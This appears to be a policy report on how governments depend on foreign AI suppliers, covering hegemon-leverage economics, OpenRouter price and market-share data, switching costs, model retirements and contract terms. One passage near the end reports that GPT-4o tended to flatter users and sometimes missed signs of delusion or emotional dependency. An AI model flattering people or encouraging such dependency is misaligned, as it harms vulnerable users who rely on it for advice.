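At an elasticity of 3, cutting the hegemon's share from 95 to 85 percent lowers the multiplier more than cutting it from 85 to 50 percent. A small alternative supplier can therefore remove much of the hegemon's power without gaining the same amount itself. Clayton and colleagues apply this to finance, where the United States and its allies often control more than 80 or 90 percent of the services a country imports. They argue that a Chinese alternative with a 10 percent share would let a medium-sized economy withstand much of that pressure without leaving it exposed to China. They also think Russia's efforts after 2014 to build its own payment system and connect to Chinese ones help explain why the financial sanctions after 2022 had a somewhat muted effect, though its energy exports probably helped too.

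The multipliers apply to the cost of the imported input, and a country's total loss also depends on how much it spends on that input and whether domestic products can replace it. Suppose AI models made up 1 percent of a country's spending on inputs and all were imported. At an elasticity of 3, the paper's benchmark formula implies that losing 95, 85 or 50 percent of these imports would cut the profits of the country's final producers by about 6, 4 or 1 percent, respectively.

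### Restraint and fragmentation

A country that expects a hegemon to take all its gains from access has good reason not to become dependent. Suppose a foreign service is worth 100 to a country and a well-used domestic one is worth 70. If people move to the foreign service, the domestic one declines until it is worth only 50. The hegemon could then demand 50 and leave the country with 50, so the country does better by barring the foreign service and keeping 70. In the basic model in Clayton and colleagues' companion paper on financial services, every country bars the foreign service, and the hegemon loses both its customers and its power.

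If the hegemon could promise never to take more than 10, the country would use the foreign service and keep 90, and the hegemon would get 10 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues show that if the hegemon commits to taking a small enough fraction, both it and the other countries are better off than under complete separation. They interpret institutions such as the World Trade Organization partly as ways for powerful countries to make this kind of promise.

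The promise works only if other countries believe it. Chavez observed that Washington's "sovereign AI" offer does not guarantee continued access, so a country that accepts it may reasonably build some protection of its own.

If many countries reduce their dependence on a hegemon separately, they can all end up worse off. A payment system is more useful when more banks use it, so each country that leaves gives the others a reason to leave too. In the basic model, every country would be better off if no hegemon existed, even though each acts sensibly given what the others do. Clayton and colleagues therefore recommend focusing diversification on the few inputs that a hegemon almost completely controls, since modest diversification there brings most of the security.

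They expect the same forces to matter increasingly for AI, but probably in a different way. A benefits office gains little directly when another country uses the same model, although it benefits if more customers share the cost of developing the next one. Thirty countries that each trained a national model would duplicate much of the work. They could protect themselves with much less duplication by all running copies of one open-weight model, as long as its developer kept publishing new versions.

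### How far the theory fits AI

All these estimates of power cover finance, manufacturing and other established trade, not AI models. Clayton and colleagues used data from 2019 and found that American power relies heavily on finance, while Chinese power comes almost entirely from goods. A separate measure of power through trade, by the economists Ernest Liu and David Yang, gives China outsized influence and the United States less than the size of its economy would suggest, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). The formula shows which facts about AI matter, but nobody can use it to calculate Washington's power until someone estimates how easily one model can replace another. That probably varies by task, since an office can replace a model that sorts letters more easily than one that drafts decisions.

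For this purpose, the shares should be grouped by the supplier's home government. Clayton and colleagues give the example of natural gas, where controlling one variety gives little power because buyers can switch to another, but controlling all of them gives great power. Similarly, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google count as one source if an American order covers them all, however hard they compete on price.

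A supplier from another country helps only if its government acts independently. Clayton and colleagues estimate that American power is much greater when allies join in, and SWIFT is Belgian. A French model would protect the benefits office from an American order only if the French government refused to go along and the French company could keep running without American chips or cloud services.

China is less likely to follow Washington's lead. In *The Great Game* (2026), Clayton and colleagues model two hegemons competing for influence over countries that buy from both. Each hegemon's technology is the country's alternative if the other cuts it off, so the rivalry can leave the country better off. The closer the two technologies are as substitutes, the more each hegemon gains by holding the other back. The paper gives the example of Chinese companies using American chips to build AI that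 competes with American products worldwide. As Chinese models improve, Washington therefore has more reason to restrict chip sales to China and to press other countries not to use Chinese AI. The benefits office may then face a demand to give up the Chinese models that protect it against an American cutoff.

Market shares can understate how much protection open-weight models offer. The formula measures shares by spending, and a model that is free to download may account for very little of it. Any number of offices can copy the same weights, whereas a small gas producer can't suddenly supply a whole continent. The supplier's government also can't use an export order to recall copies that offices already have.

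Shares can also overstate that protection if a country lacks the computers to run the models. Kimi K3 would need 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte per weight, far more than a single chip holds, and renting the computers from an American cloud company would remove the protection. Washington can threaten to withhold chips, cloud services and AI models together, as in the theoretical model's joint threats, and it has already restricted exports of advanced chips to parts of Chinese industry. A threat to withhold chips affects even an office that owns its machines, because the office will eventually have to replace them.

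The formula probably understates the immediate damage from a cut-off, because it assumes that buyers have had time to rearrange their purchases, which a benefits office with payments due on Friday can't do. The home government usually won't need to cut anyone off, however. As Clayton and colleagues point out, the most powerful threats never have to be carried out if the target complies. Few recorded withdrawals could therefore mean either that governments rarely use this power or that countries give way before an order is issued.

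## Market data: prices, market shares and how often buyers switch

In theory, a supplier can charge an existing customer up to roughly what it would cost that customer to leave. Many government agreements are confidential, so the best public evidence on whether AI suppliers do this comes from marketplaces that resell many companies' models. Buyers there pay several times more for closed models than for open-weight models with similar test scores. But suppliers have rarely raised the list price of a model that customers were already using.

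### OpenRouter and Azure

OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers one API for more than 400 models. Customers can switch models by editing one line of code, and they pay the model developer's list price plus a small fee. For *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) copied prices and token counts from OpenRouter's website and archived versions of it. They matched the models to scores on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis builds from eight benchmarks. They also had daily records of which models individual firms used on Microsoft's Azure cloud between July 2023 and June 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Microsoft and one had a post at Amazon, and both companies sell access to models. In a 2026 version for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis used only the OpenRouter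 data.

OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies that build apps, and about half of their tokens go to programming. Azure's customers are probably larger and more established, but most of them used OpenAI's models because Azure then offered few popular alternatives.

For *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski licensed OpenRouter's own records of 380 trillion tokens from January 2024 to April 2026, including what each anonymous customer paid. They estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2 percent of the world's language model use. Some of their results contradict those of Demirer and colleagues, who used data from the public website.

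### The gap between open-weight and closed models

Demirer and colleagues compared the input prices of 152 models, adjusting for index score, how much text a model can read at once and whether it reasons before answering. Open-weight models cost 87 percent less than comparable closed ones. Competition between the companies that host open-weight models explains much of this gap. In late 2025, 14 of these models had at least ten hosts each.

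Cloud providers don't compete on price for closed models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic's models at almost identical prices, probably because their contracts with Anthropic require it. A government that switches clouds but keeps Claude therefore can't expect a lower price.

Despite the gap, buyers on OpenRouter mostly chose closed models in 2025. Demirer and colleagues write that the open-weight share of tokens stayed below 30 percent, but their own weekly series rises from about 25 percent in January to 45 percent in August and falls back to 25 percent in December. In mid-April 2026, Borri and colleagues found, open-weight models handled 48 percent of tokens but received only 15 percent of spending, so the average closed token cost about five times as much as the average open-weight one.

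The shift went further over the summer. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, a paper from Italy's central bank, estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62 to 23 percent of OpenRouter's tokens between January and July 2026. Their own traffic nearly tripled, but the market grew much faster. By July, buyers were no longer ignoring the cheaper models, at least by volume.

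Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated how much customers of closed models would have saved by switching whenever an open-weight model scored higher and cost less. Average prices would have fallen by more than 70 percent, and OpenRouter's customers alone would have saved between $104 million and $146 million in 2025. Scaled up to the whole market, the estimated saving is between $20 billion and $48 billion, with a preferred figure of $24.8 billion.

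The figure for OpenRouter is much more reliable than the one for the whole market, because the scaling assumes that all other buyers buy the way OpenRouter's customers do, and those customers made up less than 1 percent of the market by Nagle and Yue's estimate. Both figures also ignore anything buyers value besides price and benchmark scores, even though a ministry might reasonably pay more for a supplier it can sue.

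### Why buyers pay more

Nagle and Yue suggest switching costs, brand loyalty, trust and reluctance to use foreign models as possible reasons, but say they can't separate them.

Switching costs probably explain little of the premium for closed models on OpenRouter itself. Customers there still have to rewrite prompts and test the new model, but the technical change is trivial, and most are small firms that don't need internal approval. Yet they too pay about five times as much for tokens from closed models as from open ones.

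Benchmarks may miss differences in quality that buyers notice. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's leading models barely changed. Customers seem to have seen the two Claude models as close substitutes for each other, but not for the other companies' models. But customers who had tuned their software to Claude would have behaved the same way, so the episode doesn't show whether customers were responding to quality.

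The extra quality matters more for some tasks than for others. In late 2025, programmers on OpenRouter used models with an average index score of 0.51, while people translating text used models averaging 0.32. Input tokens cost an average of 17 cents per million for translation and 16 cents for legal work. A benefits office that sorts and translates letters is more like these users than like programmers, and it would pay $8 per million input tokens on Claude Fable 5.2. Unlike these users, though, the office may be deciding whether a family gets its rent paid, so quality may matter more to it.

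Trust probably matters more to governments than to app developers. Taboga points out that public administrations need documented data handling, audits, storage in a particular country and a counterparty that accepts liability. Downloaded model weights come with none of these. Many administrations will also hesitate to use a Chinese company's service, because Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with state intelligence. A government can buy some of this assurance separately from the model. Microsoft, for instance, hosts models from Meta and DeepSeek on its own cloud, so the customer's contract is with Microsoft.

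Habit is the hardest explanation to test, because a buyer who stays with a supplier out of habit looks the same as one who is satisfied. The cases that Nagle and Yue counted, where the alternative was both cheaper and better on benchmarks, come closest to showing habit, but distrust of the alternative would explain them equally well.

### Turnover among models and among suppliers

The leading models change quickly. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60 percent of its tokens, and none of them had existed in February, according to Demirer and colleagues. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point that year. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, 2026) followed every model version on the marketplace until October 2026. A frontier version typically lost half of its share of spending within twelve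 weeks and 96 percent within a year. They estimate that newer models from rival companies took about four-fifths of the lost share, and the developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third.

A model's falling market share doesn't mean that its customers left. Spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year. Among versions still on sale after that year, the median one was earning only 8 percent less than at the start. Much of the turnover is therefore new spending on new models.

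Borri and colleagues found that since January 2024 the market had become less concentrated among developers when measured in tokens, but much more concentrated when measured in dollars. In January 2024, spending was as concentrated as if about five equal-sized developers had shared it; by April 2026, it was as if about three had. The dollar figure is more relevant to a government worried about its bargaining position, because it reflects the expensive work that cheap models haven't taken over.

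Larger companies seem to change supplier less often than OpenRouter's customers do. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a survey in which only 11 percent of business teams had changed model supplier in the past year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Over two years, however, Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12 to 40 percent, and OpenAI's fell from 50 to 27 percent. The paper attributes this to companies adding suppliers and seldom replacing them. Market shares can therefore change a lot while few existing customers leave their suppliers. A benefits office that already depends on one supplier is more like those existing customers than like companies spending money on a new supplier.

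Firms that split their work among several models could leave any one of them more easily, but few do. In the Azure records, the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 percent in mid-2025. Most of those firms still sent over 90 percent of their tokens to a single model, which Demirer and colleagues take as a sign that they were experimenting. On OpenRouter, Borri and colleagues found that only 36 percent of applications used two or more models in the latest month, and the median application sent everything to one. The Azure figures are a poor measure of movement between companies, because a firm using two OpenAI models counts as using more than one.

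### How much business a price rise loses

Price elasticity measures how much less customers buy when the price goes up by 1 percent. An AI supplier facing high elasticity would lose too much business to profit from raising its prices. Estimates differ widely, mostly because researchers compared different things.

In the best-known estimate, by Demirer and colleagues, a host that charged 1 percent more served about 1.11 percent fewer tokens. They compared companies that hosted the same open-weight model on the same day, which removes differences in quality between models. The estimate gives some indication of how easily buyers move between hosts of the same open-weight model, but not of how many would leave Anthropic or OpenAI, since a closed model costs nearly the same everywhere. OpenRouter also sends many requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of the response comes from its software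 rather than its customers. When Borri and colleagues repeated the comparison with the licensed records and the strictest controls, they found no statistically reliable effect of price.

Zhang and colleagues compared different models, adjusting for capability, and estimated an elasticity of about 0.7. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, estimates a far lower figure and concludes that closed suppliers keep pricing power for work that customers consider critical. Its estimate comes from a trend line across models of very different quality. Better models tend to cost more and attract more use, so this method understates how sensitive buyers are to price.

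| Source | What it compares | Fall in use when the price is 1% higher |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same open-weight model | 1.11% |
| Borri and colleagues | The same, using licensed records | No reliable effect |
| Zhang and colleagues | Different models, adjusted for capability | About 0.7% |
| *State of AI* | Models of all qualities | 0.05–0.07% |

An elasticity of 0.7 would be strange if suppliers were charging as much as they could. A supplier that raised its price by 10 percent would lose only 6 or 7 percent of its use, so it would take in more money while serving fewer tokens, and it would keep raising the price until customers became more sensitive. Zhang and colleagues note this conflict and warn that their estimate is too low if expensive models have advantages missing from the data. Suppliers may also be holding prices down to win new customers, as the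 theory of switching costs predicts for a growing market. In that case, existing customers benefit from low prices that may not last.

### Prices fall for buyers who move

Closed models keep their launch prices for most of their lives. In the 2025 data, 1.8 percent of closed-model listings changed price in a given week, compared with 5.5 percent of open-weight listings, which face competition from other hosts.

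Even so, the market as a whole has become much cheaper. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the price of a token falls by about 71 percent a year when capability, speed and a few other features stay the same. Nearly all of that fall comes from new models offering more for the money rather than from price cuts to existing ones, so customers who stay with a model pay about what they paid at the start.

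A locked-in buyer can therefore overpay even if its supplier never raises the price. Suppose the benefits office spends $2.4 million a year on a model that reasons at length before each draft. If its approvals tie it to one version, it pays $2.4 million again in the second year, when a new model with the same capability might do the work for about $700,000, less than a third as much. The 71 percent is an average over all kinds of models, so the saving on a particular system could be smaller.

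The clearest public examples of providers raising a low introductory price after customers had adopted a model involve two heavily used models. Google raised the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025, and DeepSeek raised the price of V4 Flash in August 2026. Because of these two increases, the average price of models already on the market, weighted by use, rose by about 11 percent a year.

Suppliers have also made some large price cuts. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol from $30 per million output tokens in July 2026 to $20 by 24 September, according to *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026). OpenAI cut the price of Luna, the cheapest model in the same family, by 80 percent, and Luna's output cost $1.20 per million tokens in late September. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5 in July, and Fable 5.2 costs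 a fifth less.

Buyers who want the strongest model don't always benefit from these price cuts. OpenAI's newer flagship, GPT-6 Astra, costs more than Sol did even before its price was cut. In July, the benefits office paid 4 cents to have Sol read one letter and draft a reply. The same task would cost 7.5 cents on Astra if it used the same number of tokens.

### The price of a token and the size of the bill

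Models differ in how many tokens they use to finish the same job, so the model with the lowest price per token isn't always the cheapest to use. Taboga lists the July 2026 cost of running each of several models through all the tests in the Artificial Analysis index.

| Model | Input price per million | Output price per million | Bill for the same tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
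| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

Kimi K3's output tokens cost half as much as Sol's, but running it on the test cost only 29 percent less, because it generated about twice as many tokens as the median model. GLM-5.2 had lower prices than Grok 4.5 for both input and output tokens but cost 11 percent more overall. The test questions are hard, and a benefits office's letters would need far less reasoning, so the office would have to test the models on a sample of its own letters to know which is cheaper.

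Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so the same document can produce over a third more tokens at one supplier than at another. Buyers who compare bids by price per token can therefore choose the wrong supplier.

The price customers pay per token can also differ from the list price, mostly because they get discounts for repeated text and shift to cheaper models. Demirer and colleagues thought that the average price had stayed roughly constant through 2025. Borri and colleagues used the payment records and found that it had fallen by about 30 percent in that period and by about half since the start of 2024.

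### What it costs to move a conversation

Researchers have measured only small parts of the cost of switching suppliers. In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026), Lu, Lin and colleagues tested what happens when a customer takes a long conversation history to a new supplier. The current supplier has the history in its cache and charges very little to read it again, while the new one has no cached copy and charges the full rate.

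In one experiment, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen received identical histories of 10,000, 100,000 and 200,000 tokens, in twenty rounds per length. DeepSeek already had the text cached and Qwen did not. The request to Qwen cost about 13 times as much as the one to DeepSeek for the shortest history and 26 times as much for the longest. The gap came from DeepSeek's discount on cached text, because when DeepSeek also received the history uncached, Qwen was 44 to 47 percent cheaper. Switching meant losing that discount, but there was no extra charge for being a new customer.

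Qwen would have cached the history after the first request, so in a real move the customer would pay most of the penalty only once. Even at Fable 5.2's rate, sending a 200,000-token history costs $1.60. An office with 100,000 open cases of that length would pay $160,000, which a national agency could afford. The benefits office in the running example has no such histories to move because it sends each letter as a new request. Speed may matter more than price, since Qwen took 71 seconds to begin answering the longest history when it had not cached it, and DeepSeek took 4 seconds.

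The experiment covers one pair of cheap Chinese services. It leaves out the work of rewriting prompts, reconnecting other software and retesting. Retesting may well be the largest task, because a new model can score higher on average and still fail on individual questions that the old one answered correctly. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites earlier research that found such failures when companies moved from one commercial API to another. An office that decides benefits would have to find these failures before they affected claimants.

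### Whether suppliers can lock customers in

The argument that closed suppliers can't keep prices high goes back at least to a leaked 2023 Google memo titled "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". It warned that open models were quietly taking over the market while the large companies competed with each other. Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models caught up with the best closed ones on benchmarks within three to six months, and that the delay was shrinking. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that open-weight releases limit what closed suppliers can charge for a given quality even if no buyer switches. In bargaining terms, open-weight models give buyers an outside option.

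Taboga answers that customers buy a service that includes not only the model's weights but also the software that prompts the model and handles its mistakes, connections to search and databases, fast and reliable computers, and contractual guarantees. A rival that publishes equally good weights provides none of these other parts. Customers also accumulate chat histories, access settings and tests tuned to one model's behaviour, which are awkward to move to another provider. Taboga accepts that customers may still switch when the saving is large enough, and cites Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

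The two arguments are partly about different products. For plain tokens, the evidence mostly supports the first argument, since prices for a given capability have fallen sharply and OpenRouter's customers change models often. The case for lock-in is stronger for the services around the tokens. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* describes suppliers that store a customer's memory and search index and use their own formats for connecting a model to other software. Moving all this to another supplier takes work, so switching can become harder even as tokens become cheaper.

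Nobody has yet measured how much a supplier's memory and search tools raise the price a customer will tolerate. A benefits office can limit the effect by keeping its search index, case histories and test questions in its own systems, so that it buys little more than tokens from the supplier. Using the supplier's tools instead saves months of work, but the office loses much of the protection against price increases that the price data seem to show.

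### Government buyers

Hardly any of this evidence comes from governments. Zhang and colleagues note that the OpenRouter data exclude large organisations with negotiated contracts, and they expect businesses with approved, tested systems to change models more slowly. OpenRouter attracts people who want to be able to switch, so its figures probably overstate how easily a ministry could switch. The data also exclude models that organisations run on their own machines, such as Kela's, and so understate the use of open-weight models.

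Token prices do not cover security reviews, data protection assessments or a new tender. With a token bill of $550,000 a year, the benefits office could save at most about $480,000 a year by switching to an equally capable open-weight model that costs 87 percent less. If repeating the approvals and tests would cost more than that per year of the new system's life, the office is better off staying, even though it pays nearly eight times the rival's price. Lindy's bill was large enough to justify switching, but many public services have small token bills and expensive approvals, so their suppliers could raise prices a lot before switching became worthwhile.

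A buyer's price can also rise while the public price stays the same. If a ministry negotiates a 40 percent discount for its first two years and the supplier then lets it lapse, the ministry pays 67 percent more for the same tokens. Neither OpenRouter's records nor the supplier's price page would show the increase.

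## Repeated tests and published terms: changes the buyer did not choose

A supplier can also change what the customer gets without changing the price. It may replace the model behind the service, retire the version that the office tested, or change its rules for handling claimants' data. The suppliers' own documents record many such changes in 2025 and 2026.

### Fixed versions and moving names

Every API call names the model that should answer it. Some names refer to one fixed version, and others to the supplier's newest version at the time. Developers call choosing a fixed version "pinning". GDS pinned GOV.UK Chat to one dated version of Claude in 2025.

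According to Google's change log, gemini-flash-latest, one of Google's moving names, switched to a preview (a trial release) of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. An office that used this name would have had two new models in four months without changing its own software.

Pinning only postpones the change, because suppliers retire old versions. When a version is retired, an office that tested and approved it can no longer use it. Calls to a retired Anthropic model fail, according to the company's *Model deprecations*. Google often redirects calls for its retired models to newer ones. Since December 1, 2026, calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash and been charged at the newer model's prices, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements.

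If the benefits office's drafts affect whether a family can pay its rent, a failed call may be safer than one rerouted to a model that nobody at the office has tested, provided the office still has enough caseworkers to write by hand. Everyone notices at once when the drafts stop, whereas rerouting keeps them coming.

### How much notice suppliers give

| Service | General rule | Recent cases |
|---|---|---|
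| OpenAI's API | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised ones, possibly two weeks for previews | GPT-5: six months; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: three |
| Anthropic's API | At least 60 days | 60 to 62 days for all five retirement dates announced in 2026 |
| Google's Gemini API | Announced case by case | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days; Gemini 4 Argon: 14 days |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud | Retirement 18 months after launch | Date set at launch |

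OpenAI allows itself to give less notice when safety or compliance requires it, but it gives no such reason for shutting down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, three months after the announcement. Unless OpenAI counts these as specialised models, that is half the notice it promises. One complaint on OpenAI's developer forum is that the shutdown was announced "without required notice".

Anthropic now gives customers less notice before retiring a model. In the first half of 2025, it announced the retirements of Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus about six months ahead, but in 2026 it has kept close to its 60-day minimum. It does publish an earliest expected retirement date for each new model, normally a year after launch. Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, should remain available until at least November 9, 2027.

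Google's announcements are the hardest to plan around. On September 18, 2026, it told customers that the Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice. Six weeks later it announced that it would reroute calls made to Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October as its most capable model and will reroute calls made to it to another model on December 15, nine weeks after its release.

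The same model can have a different retirement date on another company's cloud. Microsoft commits to keeping the generally available OpenAI models it hosts for 18 months, though it can retire one early over a security or compliance problem. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Anthropic's models on Bedrock, so GDS has to watch Amazon's schedule for GOV.UK Chat, not Anthropic's.

The notice needed depends on how long the office takes to test and approve a replacement. The durations below are invented, except that the trial is as long as the one GDS ran for GOV.UK Chat in 2025.

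| Step | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Run stored test questions through candidate models | 2 |
| Rewrite instructions and retune filters | 4 |
| Data protection, security and audit reviews, with a four-week trial alongside the old model | 6 |
| Final approval and gradual switch | 2 |

This adds up to 14 weeks. OpenAI's six months would leave the office about three months to spare, but the three months it gave for GPT-4o would be a week too short. Anthropic's 60 days would be more than five weeks too short, and Google's two weeks would barely cover the first step.

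But the office doesn't have to wait for the notice. If it starts testing a Claude model on launch day, it can put the model into service in week 14 and count on it until week 52. It would have to start testing the successor in week 38, after less than six months of normal service. A team that does this every year will rarely miss a deadline, but it will spend over a quarter of its time replacing models that still work.

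Suppliers also retire the tools around the model. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it would close its service for storing and running customers' tests at the end of November, along with its store of reusable prompts. It is also winding down self-service fine-tuning, and existing customers can't start new jobs after January 6, 2027. When OpenAI retires a model, it also shuts down the versions fine-tuned from it. An office that had fine-tuned a model on its own letters would then lose that version, and after the January date it couldn't use the same service to make another.

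### Telling a changed model from random variation

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), the best-known study of changes in a commercial model, Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In their first results, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 98 to 2 percent, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent.

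Both results partly reflected how the researchers set up the tests. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the first test was prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 percent. GPT-4 had mostly switched from one default answer to the other. The programs failed largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code, which the test tried to run as part of the program. The model could still write code, but a customer's software that expected bare code would have broken. An office should therefore record a changed answer format separately from a wrong answer, since a format change may take only an afternoon to fix.

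The study compared two dated versions, so it measured what happens when a customer moves from one to the next. It doesn't show that a pinned version changes silently. Complaints about undated model names, which can be switched to a newer version, are common on OpenAI's forum. In one thread from 2026, a developer reports that gpt-realtime-mini handled languages other than English worse than the dated version from October 2025. This would matter to a country whose national language is not English, but a complaint can't establish the size or cause of the change.

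The office can measure a change itself by regression testing, which means running a fixed set of questions through the old and new versions and looking for answers that got worse. Suppose it tests both versions on 2,000 past letters with agreed correct drafts, and each gets 1,900 right. The averages are equal even if the new version fails on 40 letters that the old one handled correctly and succeeds on 40 that the old one got wrong.

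Some of those 40 failures will be due to chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The office can estimate how many by running the old model twice. If 25 drafts that were right the first time are wrong the second time, only about 15 of the 40 failures come from the change of model. That is 0.75 percent of the sample, or nearly 190 letters a day for an office that receives 25,000.

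If b answers went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, the net decline is unlikely to be due to chance when b − c is larger than about 2√(b + c). With 60 new failures and 35 new successes, the difference is 25 and the threshold is about 19.5, so the new model is probably worse.

Finding rare faults takes far larger samples. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that affects one letter in a hundred, the office must test about 300 letters, and for one in a thousand it must test about 3,000. The sample must also include the right kind of letter, because testing a model on pension claims will not reveal that it misreads a housing rule.

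At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, a test of 2,000 letters costs $120, or six cents each. Most of the expense is in judging the answers. If an experienced caseworker needs three minutes to check each draft, one round takes 100 hours.

Suppliers have recently made repeat testing more laborious. Customers could previously set a model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses words, and a setting of zero made its answers nearly repeatable. Anthropic removed this setting in the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, and Google deprecated its own in July. Testers now have to run each question several times to tell a real change from random variation.

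### Changes to the contract

Standard contracts let suppliers change the terms much faster than the office can retest. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 required at least 30 days' notice for changes that the company judged material, and let others take effect as soon as it posted them. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' terms, a new agreement replaced this one on January 1, 2026.

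Under the 2025 agreement, most later changes did not apply to an order if the customer had signed an individual order form. Customers who ordered through the website did not have this protection. If an update seriously reduced what the service could do, a customer could end the agreement, but only within five business days of the notice, when the benefits office would still be running its first tests.

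Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) let Anthropic change the terms 30 days after posting the new ones, or immediately if the law required it. The terms also let Anthropic end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, and ConductAtlas quotes the same termination clause from the 2026 terms. Anthropic can therefore end a customer's contract with half the 60 days' notice it promises before retiring a model.

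Some buyers get firmer terms. OpenAI's terms for American federal agencies bind the customer to the usage policies in force when the contract took effect. A foreign ministry could reasonably ask for the same clause.

### Thirty days of claimants' data

Many customers had individually negotiated data retention terms with Anthropic. Some organisations that handle sensitive records had agreements for zero data retention, under which Anthropic keeps no copy of their requests or the model's replies. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it required at least 30 days' retention on every platform that offered the model, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. The rule overrode existing agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

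The rule also applied to customers who had bought through a cloud company to keep their data within an approved perimeter. On Amazon's Bedrock, AWS blocked calls to Fable 5 unless the customer explicitly agreed to share data with the provider. An office could refuse and use a Claude model that the rule didn't cover, so it didn't have to share claimants' letters to keep an existing service running. But an office that refused couldn't use the strongest model on the terms it had already negotiated.

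Anthropic's stated purpose was to detect misuse. A customer planning a cyberattack can split the work into many harmless-looking requests, which a supplier can connect only if it keeps them for a while. The burden fell on customers with strict privacy duties, most of whom were presumably not planning cyberattacks.

Anthropic eased the rule in September after customers objected. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a new arrangement that stores the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention, but only in their own internal business applications. That would probably include a tool that drafts letters for caseworkers but might not include a public chatbot.

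At about the same time, OpenAI was promising approved business customers zero retention on its most capable models, so competition between suppliers may have done as much as the complaints to change the rule.

### A flat rate withdrawn and a model people missed

In April 2026, Anthropic stopped customers from using its flat-rate subscriptions through OpenClaw, a popular tool for running AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the change affected millions of users, who had to pay by the token to continue. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code product, said subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". The company was short of computing capacity and gave priority to its own products and its API.

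Heavy users bore the cost, since an agent can use far more tokens in a day than a person typing questions. The benefits office, which already pays by the token, would have lost nothing and might have had faster service. A ministry whose staff had connected their subscriptions to such an agent would have had to find money for a new kind of bill.

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT drew much louder protests. The company first withdrew the model in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and the developer Simon Willison noted that users who relied on it for personal advice had no warning. OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT for good on February 13. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep it inside their custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, and developers kept access to dated versions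 through the API.

OpenAI said that retiring old models let it concentrate on those that most people use. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, about 100,000 people according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI was also concerned about safety, because GPT-4o tended to flatter its users and, the company admitted, had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Many protesters disliked its successor partly because OpenAI had added safeguards to discourage such attachments.

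The users who complained most lost something they valued, though some of them may have been better off without it. Their protest got them six more months, while business customers got seven extra weeks without campaigning publicly.

### What an office can check from outside

An office that runs the same few hundred of its own questions through the service every week can see if answers have got worse, the model refuses more often, or replies take longer. It can also compare its token counts from month to month.

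Repeated tests can't show a buyer why a model's answers changed. A worse answer might come from different weights, a new filter in front of the model, or a fault in the computers running it. A supplier that pins a version promises to keep serving it, but the buyer has no copy of the weights to check that promise against. Even if the model stays the same, a filter can send some calls elsewhere, as Anthropic's safeguards sometimes do.

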